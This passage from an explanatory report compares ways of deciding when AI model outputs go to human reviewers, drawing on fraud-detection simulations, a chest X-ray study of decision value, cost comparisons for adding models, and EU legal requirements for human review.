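An earlier paper by the same group, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. It released a data set with decisions by 50 synthetic analysts and tested three simple systems under 300 combinations of staffing and capacity. The simplest system declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest. With the full range of analysts, it had a lower error cost than the other two, which tried to match cases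 to analysts' strengths, probably because past decisions contained too few frauds to learn which analysts missed them. Matching did work better with some teams whose mistakes were easier to predict, such as analysts who mostly followed the model's score.

FiFAR also shows how quickly the benefit of review can level off. With the model alone, errors cost 918 units. The plain system reduced this to about 757 when people could review up to 20% of applications, and to about 754 when they could review up to 50%, averaged over the eight staffing patterns tested with the full range of analysts. Raising the limit from 20% to 50% therefore added almost nothing. The analysts are simulated, so the benefit could level off earlier or later for a real team, but any organisation can measure this by varying its alert rate.

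### Ranking cases by what review would change

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, explain why the benefit can run out while reviewers still know things that the model doesn't. A reviewer's opinion has value only if it could change what the organisation does. They define the value of consulting a person as the average, over everything the person might say, of

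(payoff of the best action, given the opinion) − (payoff of the model's original action, given the opinion).

If the original action remains best whatever the person says, the value is zero. A computer-checked proof shows that this value equals the standard measure of the value of information.

The platform's jointly flagged cases are an example. At the assumed prices, the platform should block any case with more than a 2.4% chance of being harmful. Reviewers would call 1,205 of the jointly flagged cases harmless, but 255 of those, or 21%, are harmful. A platform that treated the reviewer's opinion as evidence would block all 1,205 anyway, so it would gain nothing from the reviews. If it always followed the reviewer's opinion, the reviews would be costly because it would let the 255 harmful cases through.

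Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI classifier and the recorded opinions of five radiologists on five conditions. They took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the right answer. They then looked at the tenth of cases where the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most strongly, and counted how many had no decision value:

| What the payoffs reward | Call disease present above | Strongest disagreements with no value |
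|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers equally | 50% | 11.2% |
| Finding disease, five times as much | 17% | 28.3% |
| Clearing healthy patients, five times as much | 83% | 97.4% |

All three rows used the same images, classifier and radiologists. In the last row, the classifier's scores were seldom near the 83% threshold, and a radiologist's disagreement rarely moved the estimate across it. Under those payoffs, an organisation that sent its strongest disagreements to review would waste almost all of the reviewers' work.

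They also compared ways of choosing which cases a radiologist should see. With enough time to review 10% of cases, the average gain in payoff per case was:

| How the system ranks cases | Equal payoffs | Finding disease worth 5× | Clearing the healthy worth 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision value | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Distance from the cost-based threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| The classifier's uncertainty | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
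| Learning to defer | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Ranking by decision value did best in the first two settings, but it requires a model of what each radiologist would say. Ranking by distance from the threshold captured most of the gain and needs only the classifier's score and the costs. Few organisations have enough records of individual reviewers to justify a more complex method.

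Gains this large may not be typical. With equal payoffs, reviewing a tenth of the cases raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points, which is possible only if the classifier was wrong on most of the cases sent for review. Other radiologists also decided which answers counted as correct, which favours a human reviewer. The test left out the price of a review and any failure to act on the reviewer's advice.

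### Cheaper ways to settle the same cases

A confidence trigger, which sends people the cases on which one model is unsure, saves the price of a second model. On the platform, the second model costs $100 a day, as much as 67 reviews. It pays for itself if it helps the platform avoid that many reviews a day or catch one more harmful case every two days. The choice therefore depends mostly on which signal picks better cases, and in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations total doubt found more errors than disagreement did. But a confidence trigger should select cases with scores near the threshold that the costs imply, which is 2.4% on the platform. In Shah and colleagues' test, ranking by plain uncertainty, which peaks at 50%, lost a fifth of the available gain when finding disease was worth more.

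A single model that made 18% fewer errors of both kinds would match the total cost of the two models and their reviewers. One that made half as many errors would cost the platform $17,575 a day, and would still be the better buy at 11 cents more per case. An organisation should therefore check the price of a better model before it hires a review team. It can still add a second model later and apply the review rule to the remaining disputes.

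**An AI adjudicator.** The platform could have a third model examine disputes before reviewers do and pass on only those it can't clear. Suppose it clears 80% of the harmless alerts, wrongly clears 20 of the 100 harmful ones, and costs one cent per alert. Reviewers would then see 868 alerts instead of 4,040, with a yield of 9.2% instead of 2.5%, and the total cost would fall by about $3,000 a day. The higher yield might also help reviewers stay accurate. The saving would disappear if the adjudicator wrongly cleared more than about 42 of the harmful alerts.

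A third model used to settle disputes tends to repeat the others' mistakes. Disputed cases are also harder on average, so the model's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well it will settle disputes. The platform should test it on past disputes that people have settled, and keep sending reviewers a random sample of the cases it clears.

### Where EU law requires a person

The European Union requires some reviews even when they cost more than they save. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where an organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such decisions, it must let that person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. This rule can cover a declined credit application, but probably not a payment held for ten minutes.

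The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically. But if the user complains, all but small platforms must have qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint, and can't decide it by automated means alone.

The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. People must be able to understand such a system's output, override it and stop the system. The Act doesn't generally require a person to examine every case, and its list of high-risk uses exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

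The oversight duty isn't yet in force for the listed uses. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment moved their deadline to 2 December 2027 but left the duty unchanged. The law is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave more time.

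None of these laws requires an organisation to use disagreement as its trigger. When two models disagree, the organisation can send the case to a person or a third model, as long as the people affected can still reach a human where the law gives them that right. In Britain, NHS guidance for breast screening is stricter and requires human readers for both readings, so services can't make the calculated 32% saving until the guidance changes.

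Compulsory reviews come out of the budget before the review rule applies. If 200 users complained each day and each complaint took three minutes to review, the team would spend ten hours and $300 a day on them, regardless of the models' outputs.
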